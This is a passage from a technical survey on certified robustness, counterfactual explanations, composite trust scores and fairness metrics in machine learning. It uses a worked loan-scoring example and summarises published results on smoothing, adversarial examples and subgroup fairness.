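- Each leaf, the endpoint of a path through a tree, has a switch that can be on only if the input satisfies every condition along that path. Exactly one leaf per tree is on.
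- The values of the active leaves must add up to a different decision.

The solver then minimises the distance under these conditions. Suppose one tree adds 0.3 if savings exceed 0.2 and subtracts 0.3 otherwise, while another adds 0.2 if income exceeds 0.4 and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. An applicant with income 1 and savings 0.5 has a total of 0.5 and receives the loan. Lowering income alone can reduce the total only to 0.1, which is still an approval. Lowering savings to 0.2 reduces the total to −0.1, which is a rejection, so the exact radius is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30.

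The worst-case running time grows exponentially, as it does for exact neural-network verification. A solver that runs out of time still has the best counterfactual found so far and a proven limit on how close any other could be, whereas CERTIFAI provides only the counterfactual.

### Counterfactuals that stay valid

Even an exact nearest counterfactual can be poor advice, because it lies right at the decision boundary. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 0.1, and says that savings just above 0.20 would be enough. If the applicant saves that much, a small unexpected expense could put them back below the threshold.

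Virgolin and Fracaros (2023), in *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, tested such setbacks on five datasets, using realistic changes for each feature. They found that counterfactuals often failed, and that recovering could take much more effort than following the original advice or be impossible. Their genetic search accounts for likely setbacks, and does so more reliably and with less computation for features the person is supposed to change than for those that should stay the same.

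Virgolin and Fracaros use approximate checks because an arbitrary model's decision at one point provides no information about its decisions at nearby points. For a network with known weights, a certifier can check the whole region around the counterfactual. At savings of 0.35, for example, the approval holds for every change smaller than 0.15.

The advice can also differ between similar people. Let x and z be two refused applicants at a distance of ε from each other. Their distances to approval differ by at most ε, because z could first move to x and then follow x's route. The destinations can be much further apart. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the gap between them is at most

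2ε + 2‖x − x_cf‖,

where x_cf is x's nearest counterfactual. One applicant might need a small pay rise while another, almost identical, has to change several things. Artelt and colleagues found that counterfactuals in regions with plenty of real data were more stable than the nearest ones. Scores such as burden, which use only distances, avoid this particular problem if the search is exact.

Retraining a model moves its decision boundary. Ezzeddine and colleagues cite earlier work in which minor changes to the data made recourse, the route to a better decision, take up to 20 times more effort for marginalised groups. Applying interval bounds to the model's weights instead of its inputs can protect a counterfactual from this shift.

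Suppose retraining changes each of the loan score's six weights, and its constant of 0.4, by at most 0.05. For an applicant with an income of 1 and savings s below 1, the sum neuron is at least 0.95(1 + s) and the difference neuron is at most 1.05 − 0.95s. The output weights can also change, so the lowest possible score is

0.95 × 0.95(1 + s) − 1.05(1.05 − 0.95s) − 0.45 = 1.9s − 0.65.

This is positive for s above 0.342, so savings of 0.35 guarantee approval under every retrained model in the range. For this guarantee, the applicant has to save an extra 0.25 instead of 0.10.

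The bound is exact here because each weight appears only once in the calculation. In a deeper network, the same weight affects many later neurons, and interval bounds again become too loose and may reject safe counterfactuals. The guarantee also depends on the assumed range of weights. It suits small updates that start from the old weights, but retraining from a new random start can produce very different weights even with the same data.

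A lender can instead retrain the model many times and test the counterfactual on each version. If 59 independently retrained models all approve it, the lender can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such models would approve it. This works for any kind of model, but the result is statistical and assumes that the lender's next model comes from the same retraining process.

### Composite trust scores

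CognitiveScale, the company where two of CERTIFAI's creators worked, turned the method into a commercial toolkit called Cortex Certifai. It accepts only tabular data and gives each model scores from 0 to 100:

- The robustness score is based on the average distance to the counterfactuals.
- The explainability score is higher when counterfactuals change fewer features.
- The fairness score compares burdens across groups with the Gini index, a measure of inequality.

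The Certifai toolkit combines these scores with a performance measure, such as accuracy, into an overall trust score called ATX (Henderson, Sharma and colleagues, 2020). ATX is a weighted average, and users can choose the weights.

The fairness score reaches 100 when every group has the same average burden, however high that burden is. The robustness score depends on a proprietary formula, which CognitiveScale states is non-linear and preserves the order of models. Another formula that preserves the same order could still change which model has the higher combined score. Suppose model A scores 60 for robustness and 80 for fairness, while model B scores 72 and 70. B has the higher average, 71 against 70. If another formula gave A 70 for robustness and B 75, B would still rank higher for robustness, but A would have the higher average, 75 against 72.5.

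*ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and colleagues, 2022) has a similar design but replaces the genetic algorithm with the faster NICE search. NICE finds the nearest training record that has a different, correct prediction, then combines its feature values with those of the original input. If the nearest refused record for the loan applicant is (0.7, 0.1), NICE can produce (1, 0.1) but not (1, 0.19), because neither record has savings of 0.19. The distance therefore depends partly on how densely the training data cover the area near the boundary.

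ComplAI also measures drift, meaning how well a model's feature importances hold up when the data change. De and colleagues average all the scores into an "AI Trust Factor". In their test on medical insurance data, each score had equal weight:

| Model | Explainability | Robustness | Drift | Performance | Fairness | Trust factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97.67 | 3.20 | 97.90 | 92.48 | 80.77 | 74.45 |
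| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 98.49 | 58.26 | 87.74 | 93.40 | 90.31 | 85.69 |
| Support vector machine | 94.72 | 88.42 | 85.23 | 61.94 | 93.37 | 84.68 |
| Neural network | 93.65 | 89.46 | 98.65 | 95.30 | 63.06 | 88.28 |

The neural network ranks first although it has the lowest fairness score. If fairness counted for 27% of the total instead of 20%, XGBoost would rank first. Logistic regression is severely weak in robustness, with a score of only 3.20, but a reader could not tell this from its trust factor of 74.45.

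ComplAI's fairness score can miss differences in treatment because opposite differences cancel out. ComplAI compares each person with their nearest neighbour in another group, such as a woman with the most similar man. It counts the refused women whose neighbours are approved and subtracts the approved women whose neighbours are refused. If there are 20 of each among 100 women, the difference is zero and the score is a perfect 100, although 40 women received a different decision from their closest match.

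De and colleagues add synthetic counterfactuals to the data before running this test, because real neighbours can be far away in a small dataset. They present the higher fairness scores that result as better measurement. The increase is probably an artefact for disparate impact, a ratio of outcome rates between groups. Every synthetic counterfactual has the opposite decision to the person it came from, so adding one for each person brings each group's outcome rate close to 0.5, whatever the model does. The reported figures for heart disease data are consistent with this: the rate moved from 0.41 to 0.50 for men and from 0.70 to 0.48 for women, and the ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.96 without any change to the model.

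## Failures that a valid certificate leaves undetected

A model can make a bad decision even when its certificate is correct, because the original prediction may be wrong or the input may change in a way that the norm measures poorly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people tend to take "certified" to mean "secure", and that today's guarantees may offer more "security theater" than security.

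### Certificates for wrong and attacked inputs

Cullen and colleagues point out that the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example only if the original prediction is right. Papers often describe it as a lower bound without this condition. If an attacker has already altered the input, the nearest input with a different decision may be the unaltered original.

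Suppose a lender would refuse an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 0.1, but the applicant claims savings of 0.8. The loan score is then 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, and an exact verifier certifies the approval for every ℓ∞ change below 0.60. The honest applicant with savings of 0.5 gets a radius of 0.30. Both certificates are valid, but the false applicant's claimed savings differ from the true amount by 0.7, so the true application lies outside the certified region.

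*Position* describes an extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 0.75. The smoothing formula for two classes gives this classifier a radius of about 0.67σ at every input. The failure would show up in its certified accuracy, which would be only 10% with ten equally common classes, but not in a certificate for a single new input. Brau and colleagues note that no current method comes close to certifying correctness.

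Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, produced certified errors on photographs. They made changes that were large in ℓ2 but still looked natural, and smoothed classifiers gave the altered pictures wrong labels with valid certificates. They compared the average ℓ2 radii of these pictures with those of unaltered ones:

| Dataset | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Altered, mislabelled images |
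|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

A small radius is not a dependable sign of an attack. On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger radii on average, so treating small radii as suspicious would tend to flag correct labels instead. On ImageNet, this rule would help at the two higher noise levels, but not reliably. At σ = 0.50, the average radii differ by 0.23 and each group has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so any cut-off would misjudge many images. Cullen and colleagues call the rule a heuristic with no theory behind it. In their view, the only reliable information a user can act on is that an input has no certificate.

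They also warn that certificates can help an attacker, because a radius shows where searching for a different decision is pointless. They recommend showing radii only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Changes measured in another norm

A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in another, but often a much smaller one. For an input with d features, a radius of r in the ℓp norm guarantees an ℓq radius of

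min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

An ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d, where d is the number of input values. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness step. Changing every value by one step produces an ℓ2 change of 388/255 = 1.52, which is outside the certified region. Covering the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2.

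The opposite conversion weakens the guarantee just as much. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 doesn't cover a change of 9/255 in a single input value, so its guaranteed ℓ2 radius is only 8/255, or 0.031. In either case, the model may be far more robust in the second norm than the certificate proves.

Some changes that people barely notice are large in all the usual norms. For example, moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels alters the values along every edge in it. Certifiers can handle such changes by describing them with a few parameters, such as an angle of rotation, and certifying a range of those parameters instead of a range of pixel values. *GSmooth* (2022) does this with a form of randomized smoothing for transformations that include zoom blur.

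*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to inputs that an attacker can change in several ways at once. It certifies only "unsafe" verdicts, by guaranteeing that the smoothed score stays above a chosen threshold. That suits a content filter, where an attacker wants unsafe content to pass as safe. The method widens the threat model, but someone still has to specify that model in advance.

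### Fog, blur and unfamiliar data

A norm-bounded certificate for a clear photograph doesn't cover the same scene in fog, because fog changes many pixels by a large amount. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) classifies such corruptions as "safe" because the correct label stays the same however large the norm of the change. A model should still classify the foggy image correctly, but the certificate is no evidence that it does.

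A user can compute a new certificate for the foggy photograph. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured how large these new certificates are. They tested smoothed classifiers on standard sets of corrupted images, with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Their measure is the average certified ℓ2 radius, with misclassified images counted as 0. The table compares ordinary training on noisy images with FourierMix, the remedy they propose:

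| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, FourierMix | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, FourierMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| Noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | 0.435 | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.567 |
| Blur and elastic distortion | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.228 | 0.387 |
| Fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast | 0.301 | 0.384 | 0.155 | 0.239 |

With ordinary training, the average certified radius on ImageNet fell by 74% under fog and similar corruptions. Sun and colleagues trace this to the Gaussian noise used in training. The noise disturbs fine detail and broad patterns of light equally, but most of a photograph's content is in the broad patterns, so the noise is proportionally stronger in the fine detail. The network therefore learns to tolerate grain much better than haze. They rule out the explanation that foggy images are too hard to classify, because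 models trained for robustness without certificates stayed accurate on them.

FourierMix adds training images with changes spread across coarse and fine patterns, and penalizes inconsistent predictions. It raises every figure in the table, but the ImageNet radius still falls by 68% from unaltered images to foggy ones. A simpler consistency penalty without the new images had already raised the foggy figure from 0.155 to 0.220, so FourierMix's contribution on ImageNet looks small. The average radius can also drop either because individual radii shrink or because the model misclassifies more images, and the second is worse for a user.

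The choice of test set can matter even without corruption. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Certified robustness varied so much between seeds that the standard deviation exceeded the improvements reported in much of the literature. On handwritten digits, the networks that did best on one test set mostly kept their advantage on a second, but on images of frost on Mars the correlation was weak. Each certificate is still valid in such cases, but certified accuracy on one set of images does not reliably predict certified accuracy on the next.

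### Certified changes that alter the correct answer

The threat model assumes that no permitted change alters the correct answer. If the radius is too large, that assumption fails and the certificate guarantees errors. Suppose applicants with an income of 1 repay their loans only if their savings are at least 0.35. The certificate for the applicant at (1, 0.5) covers savings down to 0.20, so it also guarantees that the model approves applicants with the same income and savings between 0.20 and 0.35, who will default.

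In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) use the term "invariance adversarial example" for a nearby input with a new correct label but the same prediction. They looked for such inputs around MNIST digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 test images, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide the change. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand.

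Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new one. That happened for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at exactly this limit kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, as one would expect from its valid certificates. But its labels matched the human labels for only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade digits.

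Robust models did worse on this test than an ordinary one. On the program's images whose label had changed, a network with no defence agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS, a model designed for robustness. These percentages come from only a few dozen images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against progressively larger changes and found that agreement with people fell as robustness rose. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, though networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

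The limit of 0.4 is extreme, since a limit of 0.5 would allow any digit to be turned into a uniform grey square. Certified radii on photographs are much smaller relative to the changes that alter a label. In an example from the same paper, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, whereas Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifiers could certify only 12% of images at a radius of 3. The margin is narrower in ℓ∞. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255, only twice the usual limit, that made a cat look like a shower curtain. Excessive invariance probably affects few current certificates for photographs, but it is a reason not to pursue ever larger radii in a fixed norm.

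Finding a distance that would solve the problem is as hard as the original classification task. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest known example. With any other distance, some inputs need a larger radius than is safe for others.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures the mismatch differently, by estimating the dimension of the set of inputs that a model assigns to a class. Among robust CIFAR-10 models, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets. By one measure, the most robust model's sets still had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images. By another, they had about 150, compared with about 24. A model may therefore classify as "cat" a vast range of inputs that don't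 look like cats. The estimate covers whole classes, so it doesn't show how often a certified region crosses a true boundary.

### Classes that lose accuracy

Certified accuracy is an average over all test images, so it can stay reasonably high while the model almost never recognises one class. Smoothing can cause this even if the base model is perfect. Suppose a loan scheme for people with modest savings approves anyone with savings between 0.2 and 0.6. After smoothing with σ = 0.25, an applicant at 0.4 still gets 58% of the votes, but an applicant at 0.25 gets slightly less than half because many noisy copies fall below 0.2. The approved range therefore shrinks to roughly 0.25–0.55. Once σ exceeds about 0.30, even an applicant at 0.4 gets less than half the votes, and the scheme approves nobody.

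Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that bounded decision regions shrink in this way and measured the effect on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.12, the smoothed model classified 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles correctly. With σ = 1.00, accuracy ranged from 22% for cats, the worst class, to 68% for ships, the best.

Over the same range, the average certified radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.07. This average excludes the images the model now gets wrong, so its rise does not show that the model improved. When Mohapatra and colleagues assigned those images a radius of 0, the average peaked at 0.51 when σ was 0.50 and fell to 0.32 when σ was 3.00.

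When an ordinary network trained on clean images was smoothed with σ = 0.50, its accuracy was 98% on the best class and 0% on at least eight of the ten classes. It behaved much like Cullen and colleagues' constant classifier. Training on noisy images reduces this imbalance but does not remove it.

Adversarial training has a similar effect. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same architecture with and without adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, which has equally many images in each class. Adversarial training raised the error rate from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats and from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. Accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rose from zero to only 17% for cats, compared with about 66% for cars. These figures come from attacks, but Xu and colleagues report similar gaps with randomized smoothing.

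Robust training can widen the gap in error rates between classes. Suppose two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points, one more spread out than the other. An ordinary linear classifier already makes more errors on the wider cloud. Robust training has the same effect as moving each cloud toward the other by ε, the size of the allowed perturbation. The boundary with the fewest total errors then shifts in favour of the compact cloud, so errors fall on that class and rise on the wider one.

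Robustness still differs between classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 22 publicly available robust models and found that "cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models. Models with higher overall scores also tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. Part of that correlation may arise because low scores leave little room for a gap.

The scores that Shah and colleagues call certified are not certificates for individual inputs. The score at an input is about 1.25 times the model's lead in confidence for the correct class. That confidence depends on a temperature setting, which can be changed without altering any decision or true radius, and a valid lower bound could not rise because of such a change. The scores are better understood as a quick way to rank models. Their ranking of the CIFAR-10 models has a correlation of 0.871 with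 an attack-based ranking.

Other researchers try to reduce the gap between classes during training. Xu and colleagues limit how far any class's error may exceed the average. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) derives an upper bound on the error of a smoothed model's worst class. Its training method penalises the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each class for another.

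### The case for norm-bounded certification

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends research on certifying robustness under ℓp norms, the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It discusses why robustness matters, why norms are a sensible way to define it, and why proofs are needed.

On robustness itself, they point to physical attacks such as spectacles that fool face recognition and stickers that make a model misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Larger models and datasets have not removed the problem. They also argue that robustness is necessary for what they call conceptual soundness, because if meaningless noise changes a decision, the model must be relying on something people would consider irrelevant. Finally, accurate vision models allow stronger safety proofs for the machines that use them, and models tend to be more accurate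 where they are robust. The objections above concern what a certificate shows about robustness and do not dispute its value.

One argument for using ℓp norms is that a model that fails under tiny pixel changes is unlikely to be safe under larger ones, so ℓp robustness is a minimum requirement. Methods designed for pixel values can also provide other guarantees, since they can be applied to angles of rotation. This partly answers the objection that ℓp norms don't match the real threat, because a certifier can be adapted to a different threat if someone can describe it mathematically.

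Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define "looks the same to a person". A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect distance measure would already solve the classification task, which supports this doubt. This difficulty explains why researchers use norms, but it doesn't make a model with a large certified radius any safer.

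ℓp robustness reportedly often brings other benefits, including better performance on unfamiliar data, but smoothed models clearly did not show that improvement on Sun and colleagues' foggy images.

The strongest argument for certificates is that a proof ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the previous defence. Mangal and colleagues consider a deployed system that accepts only inputs it can certify at ε, and an attacker who can change an input by at most ε. Any input the system accepts is then within ε of the original, so the attack cannot have changed the model's decision.

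This answers Cullen and colleagues' point about attacked inputs as long as the limit holds. If applicants can misstate their savings by at most 0.30, a claim of 0.8 means true savings of at least 0.5, which the lender would approve anyway. If they can misstate them by 0.7, the certificate of 0.60 gives no protection. The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ on whether a real attacker will stay within ε. A lender who checks bank statements may be able to justify a limit, but a website that accepts photographs from strangers usually can't. An attacker can also make the system less useful by causing it to refuse to certify inputs.

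A second theorem guarantees that a model's expected accuracy is at least its certified accuracy, however an attacker alters the inputs within ε. The proof assumes that inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart and that the correct label never changes within ε of a natural input. Tramèr and colleagues' digits violate the second assumption at ε = 0.4, so the theorem rules out excessive invariance by assumption and leaves the objection unanswered. The theorem also applies only to inputs drawn from the same population as the test set, so it does not cover fog. Its guarantee is an average over those inputs, so a model can satisfy it while misclassifying most cats.

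Mangal and colleagues end by arguing that accuracy, robustness and easy certification do not have to conflict. If the classes are separated by at least 2ε, a function exists that classifies every natural input correctly and has a Lipschitz certificate equal to its true radius. They acknowledge that approximating this function takes a larger network than robustness alone would, and that training may not find it.

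The result also bears on why classifiers perform worse on some classes than others. The two classes in Xu and colleagues' example overlap, so no classifier could separate them perfectly and any boundary must favour one class. If real images of cats and dogs are far enough apart, the gaps measured so far come from current training methods and limited network size, and better training could in principle close them.

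## Fairness toolkits and proofs of fairness

Fairness toolkits compare a model's decisions across groups of people without running the model on changed inputs. Proofs of fairness cover changed inputs, and many of them use the same methods as robustness certifiers but with a different threat model, in which a person's race or sex can change.

### What the toolkits compute

Three well-known open-source toolkits are AI Fairness 360 from IBM, Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and Aequitas from the University of Chicago. All three take a list of people with each person's group, the model's decision and, for some metrics, the true outcome. From this list, Fairlearn's MetricFrame component computes any chosen statistic for each group and then the differences or ratios between groups (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, *Fairlearn*, 2023).

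The basic quantity is a group's selection rate, the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. For groups A and B with selection rates s_A and s_B,

selection-rate ratio = s_B / s_A,

statistical parity difference = s_B − s_A.

Equal rates give a ratio of 1 and a difference of 0. Neither metric uses the true outcomes, but equalized odds does. It holds when the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. For a lender, the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, and the false negative rate is the share of reliable borrowers who are refused one.

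The toolkits summarise equalized odds in different ways. Suppose the lender's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for B's defaulters than for A's, but 20 points lower for B's reliable borrowers than for A's. Fairlearn reports the larger gap, 0.20. AI Fairness 360's average odds difference is the mean of the two signed gaps, which is 0. Its version of the metric with absolute values gives 0.20.

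*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) divides each group's rate by that of a reference group and counts the result as fair if the ratio lies between τ and 1/τ. With τ = 0.8, the "80% rule", the permitted range is 0.8 to 1.25.

AI Fairness 360 started in 2018 with 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018, *AI Fairness 360*). Development has since slowed. Version 0.6.1, which Snyk's *aif360* page dates to April 2024, was still the latest on the package index ecosyste.ms almost two years later. Fairlearn is more active, and piwheels' *fairlearn* page lists new versions in October 2025 and June 2026. The October release added a method for re-encoding people's data so that it reveals less about their group, according to Fairlearn's *v0.13.0* notes. Oracle's Guardian AI toolkit gained a test for language models in March 2025 which, according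 to Oracle's *Release Notes*, measures whether a model's text is more toxic when it concerns one group than another.

### Equal rates with unequal distances, and the reverse

Suppose everyone who applies to the lender has an income of 1. The loan score then approves anyone with savings above 0.2. Each of two groups has 100 applicants, and every approved applicant has savings of 0.5.

In the first case, the lender approves 50 applicants in each group. The refused applicants have savings of 0.1 in group A and −0.1 in group B. In the second case, the lender approves 60 applicants in A and 36 in B, and all refused applicants have savings of −0.1. In both cases, all the approved applicants would repay and none of the refused applicants would.

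| Measure | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Statistical parity difference | 0 | −0.24 |
| Equalized odds | Holds | Holds |
| Refused applicants' distance to approval, A and B | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| Smallest robustness radius | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The first lender gets a perfect result on every group metric in the table, although B's refused members are three times as far from approval as A's. Burden, the average distance to the nearest counterfactual, would show this difference. If everyone's savings rose by 0.15, all of A's refused members but none of B's would get a loan, and the selection-rate ratio would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 without any change to the model.

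For the second lender, an exact verifier certifies all 200 decisions against every ℓ∞ change below 0.30. These certificates contain no information about groups, so they do not show that the selection-rate ratio is well below 0.8. The low ratio does not prove that the model is unfair, since its predictions are all correct and the gap comes from a difference in savings. But without a group statistic, no one would have reason to ask why the savings differ and whether the lender should act on that difference.

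### How the choice of metric changes the result

Suppose three groups have approval rates of 50%, 60% and 72%. If the middle group is the reference, the other groups' ratios are 0.83 and 1.20, and the model passes the 80% rule. If the lowest group is the reference, the highest group's ratio is 1.44, and the model fails. Saleiro and colleagues list several reasonable choices of reference, including the largest group and a historically favoured one.

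The same metric name can also mean different things in different papers. Most work on fairness uses "statistical parity" to mean equal selection rates, but Saleiro and colleagues use it to mean that each group makes up an equal share of all the people selected. A lender that approves 10% of 900 men and 10% of 100 women satisfies the usual definition but falls far short of the other, because it approves 90 men and 10 women.

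Some fairness criteria conflict mathematically. When two groups differ in the share of members who would repay a loan, no imperfect model can equalise the share of approved applicants who repay, the share of reliable borrowers refused and the share of defaulters approved (the false positive rate). Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. The lender approves 40 reliable borrowers and 10 defaulters in A, and 16 reliable borrowers and 4 defaulters in B. In both groups, 80% of approved applicants repay and the lender refuses 20% of reliable borrowers. But the false positive rate is 10/50, or 20%, in A and 4/80, or 5%, in B. To raise B's rate to 20%, the lender would have to approve 16 of its defaulters, and then only half of B's approved applicants would repay.

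Such a conflict lay behind the public dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Bellamy and colleagues describe the dispute as fundamentally about which fairness metric was right. The choice of metric doesn't always matter so much, since in their own tests on the Adult census data, four common metrics seemed to rise and fall together.

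### Subgroups that single-attribute tests miss

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a model that approves all Black men and all white women and refuses everyone else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the model approves half of the applicants of each sex and each race. Tests on race alone or sex alone therefore show perfect parity, although the model approves no Black women.

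They propose testing many subgroups at once and weighting each gap by the subgroup's size:

|difference in selection rate| × share of the population ≤ γ.

Weighting each gap by the group's share of the population prevents a few people from dominating the result, but it also hides large gaps for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population and its selection rate is 50 percentage points below the average, its weighted gap is only 0.005.

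Checking every subgroup becomes impractical, because 18 yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 full combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst subgroup is as hard as a standard learning problem for which no fast method works in all cases. The proof also suggests a practical approach, in which an auditor trains a second model to predict the first model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the second model succeeds, the people it predicts will be approved form a subgroup with an unusually high selection rate.

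They built this into a training method in which a learner and an auditor take turns. The auditor finds the subgroup with the largest gap, and the learner adds a penalty for it. They tested the method by predicting which of 1,994 US communities had high crime rates, using 18 protected attributes that mostly describe racial composition and income. The resulting classifiers had much lower error than the 30% from always predicting low crime, and much smaller gaps in false positive rates than training without the penalty would leave.

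The auditor in this experiment used linear regression, which would miss the subgroup in Kearns and colleagues' own example because neither race nor sex predicts the decision there unless the regression includes their combination. As with a search for counterfactuals, anyone can check an unfairly treated subgroup once it is found, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

Hidden gaps also occur in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common bias-reduction methods often met their targets for single attributes but left substantial gaps between intersecting subgroups. AI Fairness 360 later added the subgroup metric and the training method, according to release notes on Safety CLI. For distances to approval, Ezzeddine and colleagues describe FACTS, a tool that searches the data for subgroups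 whose members have a harder route to a better decision.

### Small groups and noisy metrics

Subgroup tests need many people in each group. With 100 applicants per group, approval rates of 60% and 36% have a ratio of 0.6 and differ by 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 37 points. With 25 per group, 15 and 9 approvals give the same rates, but the interval includes zero. Even if the lender approves 50 of 100 applicants in both groups, the underlying rates could differ by up to 14 points in either direction.

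*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed thresholds with a test that takes group size into account. The test uses a standard large-sample interval if the counts of approvals and refusals are all at least 30, both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian interval, treating all rates as equally likely at first and then updating on the data. It reports a gap only if the interval excludes zero.

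They also calculate the group size below which no result would count as evidence of bias. If a model refuses half of all people, it must refuse at least 9 members of a group of 10 for the test to report a disadvantage. If it refuses 90% of all people, a group of 34 is too small for the test to report a disadvantage, even if the model refuses every member.

In experiments on COMPAS and Adult, Ferrara and colleagues trained a model on each of 20 random splits of the data and compared their test with a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points. For one small COMPAS group, the threshold indicated bias in about half of the splits, while the test never did. For one large Adult group, the gap stayed under the threshold but was statistically significant according to the test.

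A statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter. With 10,000 people in each group, approval rates of 50% and 52% differ significantly. Testing many groups also causes false alarms. The COMPAS data have six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which make 83 groups, counting each category alone and every combination of race, age and sex. At the 5% level, testing each group separately could give about four false alarms even for a perfectly fair model.

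Fairlearn has offered confidence intervals since *v0.10.0*. It estimates them by bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the data and recomputes the metric on each. In an example from the guide *Confidence Interval Estimation*, groups of 7 and 11 people have selection rates of 0.71 and 0.45. The middle 68% of the bootstrap results runs from 0.50 to 0.89 for the first group and from 0.33 to 0.58 for the second, so the ranges overlap. The guide warns that overlap does not show that two groups are equal. Bootstrapping fails when all members of a small group receive the same decision. If the model rejects all five members of a group, every new sample has a selection rate of zero, and the interval has no width.

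Bellamy and colleagues saw the same instability when they split each dataset at random 25 times. Fairness metrics varied far more than accuracy, especially on the German Credit data, which have only 1,000 records.

### Individual fairness as a robustness property

Group metrics do not measure whether two similar people receive the same decision. Dwork and co-workers formalised individual fairness, the idea that similar people should be treated similarly, as a Lipschitz condition, which limits the difference between two people's outputs by a measure of the distance between them. If that distance ignores race, two people who differ only in race must get the same output.

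A certifier can check the corresponding property for decisions by letting the protected attribute change freely. The lender in the earlier example subtracts 0.1 from the score of everyone in one group. The applicant at (1, 0.5) scores 0.6 outside the group and 0.5 inside it, so the lender approves the application either way. If income and savings can also change by up to ε, the lowest possible score is 0.5 − 2ε. The approval is therefore certified against changes in both group and finances for ε below 0.25, compared with 0.30 if the applicant is outside the group and membership stays fixed.

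This result covers only one applicant. An applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 0.22 scores 0.04 outside the group and −0.06 inside it, so the decision depends on group membership. A lender could certify every applicant in a test set and miss this dependence if none of them had savings between 0.20 and 0.25. Proving that a model is fair to everyone requires a search over all possible pairs of people who differ only in the protected attribute.

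The proof is trivial if the model doesn't use that attribute, because changing the attribute can't affect the score. The second lender above uses only income and savings, so all its decisions pass this test, yet its selection-rate ratio is 0.6.

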